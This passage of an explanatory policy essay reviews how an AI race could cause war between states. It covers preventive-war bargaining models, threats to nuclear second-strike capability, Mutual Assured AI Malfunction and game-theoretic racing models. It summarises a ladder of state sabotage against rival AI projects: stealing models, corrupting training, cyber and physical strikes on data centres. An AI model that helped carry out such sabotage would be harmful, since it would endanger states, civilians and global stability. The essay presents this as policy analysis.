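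Intrusions also make promises harder to enforce. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an undated blog essay, argues that a non-aggression pact can't be enforced against hiding an AI in a radar or communications system if nobody can detect it. The essay suggests that rivals might settle into constant minor sabotage, with each act too small to detect.

Greater transparency would reduce the problem of private information, but it could also show a declining power exactly how fast it is falling behind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that transparency would probably reduce the risk of war on balance, though it could backfire.

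### Speed and the first shot

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff. States are in a similar position when a surprise attack greatly improves their odds of winning. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war then shrinks by the difference between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second. For example, if war would lose each side the equivalent of 20% of the value of what they are disputing, some deals survive when the first to strike wins 60% of the time, but none do when it wins 75% of the time.

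Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone often causes wars. In July 1914 European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A first-strike advantage more plausibly narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war and makes other problems harder to solve. This is less reassuring for AI, because leaders would have no such experience of living with weapons that change every few months.

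Not all offensive technology has this effect. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, cautious leaders may find war less attractive, which can widen the bargaining range.

Faster decisions leave less time to find a deal. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, perhaps so far that some state delegates nuclear launch decisions to AI. Several governments have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but they are not sure that every nuclear power would keep such assurances. There is a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if the leadership was dead. Automation might also appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An automated system could be more rational than a frightened leader, but it could also miss something people grasp intuitively or be manipulated by an adversary.

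### Stakes that are hard to split

Fearon thinks truly indivisible stakes are rare, since states can pay each other, link one issue to another or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts through lotteries. Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. Both sides would be better off with a lottery that had the same odds as war and none of the damage, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

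AI could create new disputes of this kind. In one example from *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, one state might insist that nobody build powerful AI while another is determined to build it. In another, a state forbids creating systems that can suffer, while a rival wants complete freedom in what it builds. Supremacy also looks indivisible, because two states cannot each be able to override the other. They could share control of the system that confers supremacy, but only if each trusted the other not to seize the system.

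### No peaceful outcome, or a missed one

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* distinguishes two ways peace could fail while AI is automating research. In "fundamental instability", no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone has an interest in maintaining. In "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists but leaders do not reach it.

The first row of the table, where the declining side's chance of victory falls from 0.8 to 0.2, is a case of fundamental instability. Peace is possible in the second row, where the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the rising side could easily offer too little. The declining side can expect 0.9 from war and only 0.1 from the second period if there is peace, so the rising side must give it at least 0.8 of the first period's prize. Because the odds today are even, the rising side might think half is a fair offer, but that would give the declining side only 0.6 in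 total, and it would go to war.

The essay lists other reasons powers might fail to reach a peaceful outcome. The only workable arrangement may be complicated and unprecedented, and leaders may not have time to build trust in it. National pride may rule out any treaty that gives up sovereignty. A dictator who expects AI to replace the people the regime depends on may stop caring whether they oppose a nuclear war.

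Failure to navigate is probably the easier of the two to prevent. The essay recommends explaining the strategic situation to decision-makers early and working out ways to share power as well as wealth, since many people and institutions want power for its own sake. It cautions that temporary pauses in AI development could make the period afterwards more explosive, especially if some states kept working in secret. These measures would do little in the first row, where preventing war requires making the power shift smaller or slower, or making the rising side's promises enforceable.

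The essay doesn't estimate the risk of war, but it argues that even complete ignorance about whether AI will raise or lower that risk is a reason for concern. Suppose AI is as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth of its present level as to multiply it by ten. The average of these two outcomes is about five times the present risk.

### Whether a power would really attack

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that a race between the United States and China to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then superintelligence, poses three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might provoke a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

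They give several reasons to doubt that either country would strike first. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not destroy a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless, and they find it hard to imagine either government doing so.

The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues still think a government might do so again if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate, though by then there might be little time left for an effective attack. They also expect an AI race to increase the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced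 chips, would end in war.

Some people in Washington already want to prepare for such an attack. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has urged American agencies to start assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI, including military strikes on its data centres.

Yet Rendall and colleagues doubt that a full race is under way. China does not appear, at least in public, to be talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They fear that American talk of a race could start one by convincing Beijing that it has to compete.

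Their third danger, loss of control, changes the bargaining because a country gains no advantage from a superintelligence it cannot control, and everyone else may suffer too. If both governments believed this was likely, they would have a common interest in stopping, or at least in sharing safety research. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a government that expected a rival to lose control of its project would have a new reason to attack that project, even if it did not fear the rival itself.

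### What more than two powers add

The model so far has two sides, but n powers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could fight. Two powers form one pair, five form ten, and ten form 45. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of war per year, the chance of at least one war in 50 years would be about 10% with two powers and 63% with five.

This overstates the effect, because some pairs of powers have no serious quarrel. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites research finding that roughly 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of wars. A new AI power adds little danger if it is friendly with all the others, but a lot if it is already an enemy of one of them.

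A third power also makes it harder to find a division that lasts. Suppose three equally strong powers share $100, and any two of them are certain to defeat the third. If fighting costs each attacker $20, an equal split is safe, because two attackers would end up with $60 between them, less than the roughly $67 they already hold. If fighting costs each attacker only $10, they would end up with $80, and no split is safe because some pair always holds $67 or less. Two powers with even odds of winning and costs of $10 each could still settle on any split that gives each between $40 and $60. Autonomous weapons that make attacking cheaper could therefore be more destabilising among three powers than between two.

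A change of alliance can also shift power suddenly, even if no one builds anything. Suppose A and B are equally strong, C is as strong as both together, and chances of victory are proportional to strength. A then wins 75% of the time with C on its side and 25% with C against it. If A learns that C is about to switch sides, and C asks nothing for its help, then in the two-period example A gets 1.4 from war now and at most 1.15 from peace. But when there are more than two powers, a declining power can also look for an ally against the rising one instead of attacking.

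### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

A war between great powers may also start from a civil war, a proxy war or a war involving smaller states. Kempkey and colleagues break the direct route into four factors: how often such wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to defuse that pressure fail.

The historical objection is that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high and that the superpowers managed it, sometimes barely. Suppose, for illustration, that a decade has ten small wars, with great powers on opposing sides in 30% of them and serious pressure to escalate in 20% of those. If leaders defuse 95% of the dangerous cases, the expected number of great-power wars is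 0.03 per decade. If they defuse only 80%, it is 0.12. Four decades without such a war would be unsurprising at either rate, so the Cold War is weak evidence about which rate was the true one. Chinese and American troops also fought each other in Korea, so the period did include direct combat between great powers if China counts as one.

AI could weaken the conditions that kept local conflicts from escalating into war between great powers. According to Kempkey and colleagues, Cold War leaders had hours to decide, reliable channels to each other, and proxies whose distance from their patrons limited escalation. An autonomous weapon in a proxy war might misidentify a target and hit a great power's forces, and fabricated videos might make it hard to establish what had happened. Some of today's disputes have great powers on both sides. China's pressure on Philippine vessels in the South China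 Sea could trigger the American defence treaty with the Philippines, and India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time.

Small wars can also raise tension between great powers indirectly, without drawing them into the same battle. States sometimes switch patrons, as military governments in the Sahel did when they expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries, and rivals may then test the new commitments. Cheap drones make it easier for one patron to replace another. Small wars also serve as testing grounds for AI weapons, which encourages rivals to arm. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

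Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that these effects raise the risk than that the increase is large. Proxies can also restrain escalation, because they let a great power pursue limited aims while denying involvement. Russia used them in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the worst escalation came in 2022, when it invaded openly.

### Reasons to expect less war

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that economic growth from AI might make peace more attractive by easing tensions and reducing scarcity. In Fearon's model, richer countries have more to lose from war, which widens the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting. Higher costs do less to deter a preventive war, because they also weaken the declining side's later bargaining position. In the first row of the table, doubling the cost of war to 0.2 lowers the value of attacking to 1.4 and the value of the best possible peace to 1.0,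 so the incentive to attack remains. Peace becomes possible only when war costs at least 0.6. A nuclear war might easily cost that much, unless leaders believed that the whole future was at stake. In the ten-period example, a declining side with even odds of winning would attack unless war cost it at least four periods' worth of the prize.

AI might also reduce misperception, since it may be less prone than people to emotion and faulty reasoning, and it could help monitor arms agreements. Governments would then be less likely to miss a peaceful outcome. But this would not help two governments that already understand their situation correctly and have no deal that both would keep.

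The most direct reply to the preventive-war argument is that power may shift too slowly to make war the better choice. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' view that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production and become part of ordinary practice, which limits how fast an economy can accelerate. The same delays would probably slow a shift in military power. In the third row of the table, the declining side's chance of winning falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, and peace can offer it more than war. But war can still be the better choice when the decline is gradual. If the chance falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2 over three periods, and the winner keeps the prize for all three, war at the start is worth 2.3 and peace at most 1.9, because the prize lasts longer.

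An early lead in AI may also not become a lead in power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* describes how Washington or Beijing might lose influence as well as gain it as AGI develops. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that existing political and military realities would limit what superior intelligence or greater speed could achieve. Preventive and pre-emptive wars over AGI should therefore be unlikely, to the extent that policymakers share this view. But a government decides whether to attack based on what it believes about its rival's AI, so one that wrongly expects permanent defeat has the same motive for war as one that expects it correctly.

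## Whether deterrence would keep the peace among AI powers

A declining power has a motive for preventive war only if it expects a stronger rival to dictate terms later. Nuclear weapons may prevent the rival from doing so. If a state can still destroy its rival's cities after falling behind in everything else, the rival's lead in AI may bring wealth and better armies, but not the ability to conquer that state. Some strategists doubt that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. They propose another kind of deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

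### What nuclear deterrence rests on

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND, includes an essay by Fearon on whether AI could take this ability away.

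Fearon explains that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the US population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can win. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a state's survival much better than they protect marginal territory.

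Nuclear deterrence also protects only some of the possible AI powers, since Japan, South Korea and the Gulf States have no nuclear weapons of their own.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the threat from AI in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They described three ways a state could remove a rival's second strike: destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives.

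### How AI might weaken it

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough. The defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, and a single submarine that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads.

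Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI seems well suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can review. But countermeasures are cheap. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive its launchers faster without needing AI as good as its rival's.

A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it is often much cheaper to add decoys than interceptors. Fearon argues that even if a shield were perfect, the other side could deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle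 them in, as criminals do with drugs.

Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks on command networks. Merely delaying an order to retaliate might give an attacker time to destroy more weapons. But an attacker can't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and retaliation may not depend on the network. British submarine commanders, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

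A disarming strike has to destroy all of a rival's launchers at once. If the rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 82%, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance of retaliation. Fearon adds that nobody could estimate these percentages reliably, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. Failures may also happen together, for instance if one type of decoy fools every sensor.

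Experts disagree about how much retaliation a state would risk. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's arsenal would achieve little, since the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A leader who shares that view might consider a first strike even if AI left it far from perfect.

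### Physics, cost and speed

Some obstacles to a disarming strike come from physics or from missing information. A nuclear weapon may be unable to destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, even if the attacker knows where it is. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice in advance.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the cost of missile defence is what mainly protects deterrence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still pays $1 million per missile, the defender has the advantage. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, but this example needs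 a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper than either.

Whether submarines can stay hidden may also depend partly on how much a rival can spend on finding them. Radar can't penetrate water, but Pimpale writes that satellites with the right kind of laser could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, although only underwater drones could follow them continuously. A rich enough state might therefore be able to search much of the ocean.

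Whether countermeasures work in practice depends on timing. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the American navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Bureaucracy and testing would slow both an attacker with new AI and the defender.

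A rival would probably notice thousands of new satellites or ocean sensors in time to respond, but it might not notice that AI had become much better at interpreting intelligence the United States already collects. This is the weakest point in the case for nuclear stability, because a state can't adapt to a threat it doesn't know about. Only the attacker's doubt would then protect the rival, since a president would have to risk American cities on a system that had never had a real test.

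Adapting to AI can make war more likely. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and local commanders with authority to fire may misjudge a crisis. Pimpale expects threatened states to rely more on launch on warning, firing before incoming warheads land. Governments say humans will stay "in the loop" of nuclear decisions, but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have not agreed on definitions or rules for this.

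Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more that leaders in an intense crisis might each fear that the other is about to attack. There is therefore a fairly strong case that nuclear weapons would deter deliberate conquest, unless AI advances much faster than forces can adapt. The case that they would prevent a war started by accident or panic is weaker.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

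Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of a disarming strike more seriously. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might find every hidden launcher or build a working missile shield. They expect rivals to act before that happens, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power threatens to disable any rival project that aims at dominance, because a rival that succeeds could dictate terms and one that loses control of its AI would endanger everyone.

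Hendrycks and colleagues lay out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage, such as reading developers' messages.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers steal a model, spoil its training or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

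Deterrence works only if each side can see enough of the other's projects to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs ordinary services. Each must also know that the other is ready to act. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a rival's code and report only whether it kept to agreed limits.

AI projects must also stay vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars. They want states to agree not to build them. They also recommend placing data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

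Despite its name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction because a power following it attacks before its rival has superintelligence, rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM would make first strikes a policy.

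### Would the threat of sabotage work?

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would deter a state that sees superintelligence as the way to permanent security. Suppose success is worth 100 units to the state, an attempt costs 5, and sabotage stops nine attempts in ten. An attempt is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 units on average, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage alone deters it only if it stops more than 95% of attempts. If the saboteurs also inflict 10 units of other damage each time they stop a project, the average falls to −4 and the state holds back. Deterrence then depends on punishment, which Abecassis considers far more likely to escalate.

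Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay projects more often than it makes them fail, because developers can restore a saved copy of a model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a determined state, because the threat of sabotage makes the state spend money on protection and discourages it from using the riskiest methods. Those effects would slow a race but not prevent it.

Another objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a military response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research. They also argue that a red line can deter even if it is vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would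 bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down the grid.

The comparison is imperfect, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a government must see inside a rival's laboratories to know whether the rival has automated its research. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a government can't make a precise threat until it knows what its rival is doing.

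States might also hide or disperse their computing. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could train models across many sites, move work after an attack and rebuild what they lose. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development still needs enormous data centres, which are hard to bury because of the heat they produce, and that protecting them would slow the leader down. This reply is convincing only as long as frontier development needs so much hardware in so few places.

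Sabotage is also easy to misread. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for an attack. But a developer who mistakes sabotage for a bug won't know it was a warning to stop, and developers who expect sabotage may see an attack in an ordinary bug. An open attack is a clearer warning, but it is riskier. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and colleagues want powers to explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance. This might help with open attacks, but governments are unlikely to announce covert attacks.

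Deterrence also depends on how fast AI progresses. Abecassis fears that automated research could go from permitted work to a decisive advantage before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify an attack. Rivals would then also have less reason to fear a sudden loss of power. MAIM fits best when progress is slow enough for rivals to notice but fast enough to frighten them.

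Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, and that rational states would escalate anyway unless they cooperated. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they disperse and protect their systems so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

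The two approaches conflict, because under MAIM a well-protected project looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. A country's own resilience should calm its fear of an attack on its AI, but a rival's resilience alarms a country that fears permanent inferiority, because it removes the last means of stopping that rival.

IAPS estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI development. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, IAPS gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months and, if they would, a 60% chance that Washington would back down instead of risking a world war. The combined probability is about 25%. The three inputs are one researcher's judgement. Setting each at 80% would raise the result to 51%, and setting each at 50% would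 lower it to about 13%. Even if MAIM did emerge, IAPS thinks it could not last for years unless each side could verify what the other was doing.

The argument that the threat of sabotage creates stability fails if a state can hide its project or wants to win so badly that delays don't discourage it. A weaker version still holds. As long as frontier AI depends on huge, visible data centres, the leading state can't count on finishing without being sabotaged, which gives it a reason to negotiate.

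### More than two powers

Additional nuclear powers make a disarming strike less attractive. An attacker that disarmed one rival would still face the others, so it would have to disarm them all at once or trust them not to intervene. But the smaller nuclear powers would probably be the first to lose their deterrents. A missile shield that Russia could overwhelm might stop a small arsenal. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would threaten its entire deterrent.

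Having more AI powers tempts each to free-ride on sabotage by the others. Suppose that each rival gains 10 if a dangerous project is stopped, and that whoever attacks it loses 5. A lone rival would attack, but if there are several, each would rather let another take the risk. In the standard game-theoretic solution, where identical rivals choose independently and each attacks with the same probability, the chance that anyone attacks falls from 75% with two rivals to 60% with four.

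Mistaken attacks become more likely with more rivals, for the same reason as in the unilateralist's curse. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmless project and attacking it, the chance of at least one such attack is 10% with one rival and 34% with four. More powers could therefore mean fewer justified attacks and more unjustified ones.

Sabotage is also harder to attribute when there are more powers. The victim has one obvious suspect in a world of two powers, but four in a world of five. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, and a third power might stage an attack to set two rivals against each other. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a developer whoever the saboteur is. But a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous has less reason for restraint,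 and a victim who guesses wrong may retaliate against an innocent country.

A saboteur must also consider who else would benefit. If the United States crippled China's leading project while another power was close behind, that power would move up. If the two leaders kept sabotaging each other, a third power could take the lead.

Countries that are weak in AI may be the most dangerous saboteurs. IAPS notes that Russia could have more reason than China to attack, because it can't compete in AI by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Rivals could hardly deter it by threatening its AI projects, since it has little to lose there, and its nuclear weapons make harsher retaliation dangerous.

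Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips away from reckless states so that only rational powers take part in MAIM. But a state without advanced chips could still pay criminals to cut a data centre's cables, one of the methods IAPS lists. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller suggests combining threats with rewards, such as agreements to share technology. A share in the benefits of AI would give a weak power something to lose, provided it believed the leader would keep sharing after winning.

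## Game models of racing and restraint among rivals

Sabotage and retaliation hold a rival back by threatening it, but rivals might also hold back voluntarily if each would rather develop AI slowly alongside the others than rush. Game theorists study this choice with simple models in which each side either races, putting speed ahead of safety, or holds back. In these models, whether restraint can last depends mostly on how each side ranks the possible outcomes.

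### Two dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whether or not the other races. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the following payoffs to describe how advocates of racing see the contest. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

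In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real payoffs look more like these:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 5 if it and B both hold back, and only 3 if it races alone. If B races, A still does better by racing too. Both states holding back and both racing are therefore equilibria, in which neither state can gain by changing only its own choice.

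Assurance alone can stop a race in the trust dilemma but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability q. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 5q to A and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so A holds back if q is above one third. Inspections that raised A's confidence from 20% to 50% would therefore be enough to stop A from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, A races even when it is certain B will not, so an agreement has to change the payoffs as well as provide information. A penalty of 1.5 for racing would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A penalty above 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

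Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use the payoffs, the odds of being first and the danger of accelerating to work out which dilemma applies. Suppose the country that develops AGI first gets 10 and the other gets 2. At equal speed, each has a 50% chance of being first, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 80%. Accelerating alone therefore adds 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4 to its expected payoff. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2.4 and a trust dilemma if c is above it.

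Once one country accelerates, both suffer c whatever the second country does, so the danger no longer gives the second a reason to hold back. The model also assumes that the two governments agree about the danger. If one puts c at 3 and the other puts it at 1, the sceptical government accelerates, and the worried one follows if it expects this. Inspections would not help, because they would only confirm that the sceptic is racing.

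*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma with a shorter argument. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This definition leaves out the danger from AI itself, so a state that cares only about security in this sense will always race. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that governments value relative power above safety.

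### Racing to the Precipice

The tables above treat the danger of racing as fixed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how much danger to accept. Their race works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
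3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is "enmity", which may grow if the powers' interests diverge. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters, so if µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

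Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. However, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut costs it d in added danger. The gain and the loss balance at

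s = µ/(e × n)

or at full precautions if this comes to more than 1.

With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams still run a 60% risk of disaster. The table adds values calculated from the paper's formulas, also with µ = 1, for cases where teams know more.

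| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest in every case when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake it. For example, suppose a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own (e = 0.5) and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader then sets its safety level at 0.4. The runner-up could win only by going below 0.2, and a 20% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 40% chance of the leader's. If the runner-up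 were closer, the leader would have to take more risk.

More information can also lower the danger. With two teams and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. If capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27%, because the best two of five are usually close in capability.

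Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging teams, and favouring research paths where taking risks gains little. The advice to lower enmity is the most reliable, since it reduces the risk in all three information cases. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of µ for real AI development and all teams in the model are equally hostile and equally willing to gamble.

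### Four worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two self-interested states would pause developing superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. They base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control.

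Four quantities determine what the states do. The first is the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard. The second is the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The third, C, is the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win. The fourth, σ, is technological uncertainty; the higher it is, the less a lead in capability predicts who will win.

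Different values produce four "worlds":

- Preemption: both states race.
- Trust: both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- Safe Harmony: both pause.

Two thresholds for each state separate these worlds. Let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let r be the 15% risk. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is above

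W × L × (1 − exp(−r/σ))/r − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if C is above

W × L × (1 − r) × (exp(r/σ) − 1)/r − 1

When states are equally capable, L is 0.5. The table shows the two thresholds for this case and how they move when one quantity changes. Between the thresholds, the states are in the Trust world.

| Equally capable states | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
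|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, r = 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W falls to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ rises to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| r falls to 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Sharing the benefits of AI lowers both thresholds, as does uncertainty about whether racing would bring victory. If governments think racing is less risky, they need to fear a catastrophe more before a joint pause becomes stable.

The outcomes change when one state has a lead. Suppose the frontrunner is 0.2 ahead, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, so that it wins 88% of the time if both states do the same. Both then race if C is below 1.4, and both pause if C is above 3.6. Between those values the outcome is Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The frontrunner is likely to win without taking the risk of racing, but the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone.

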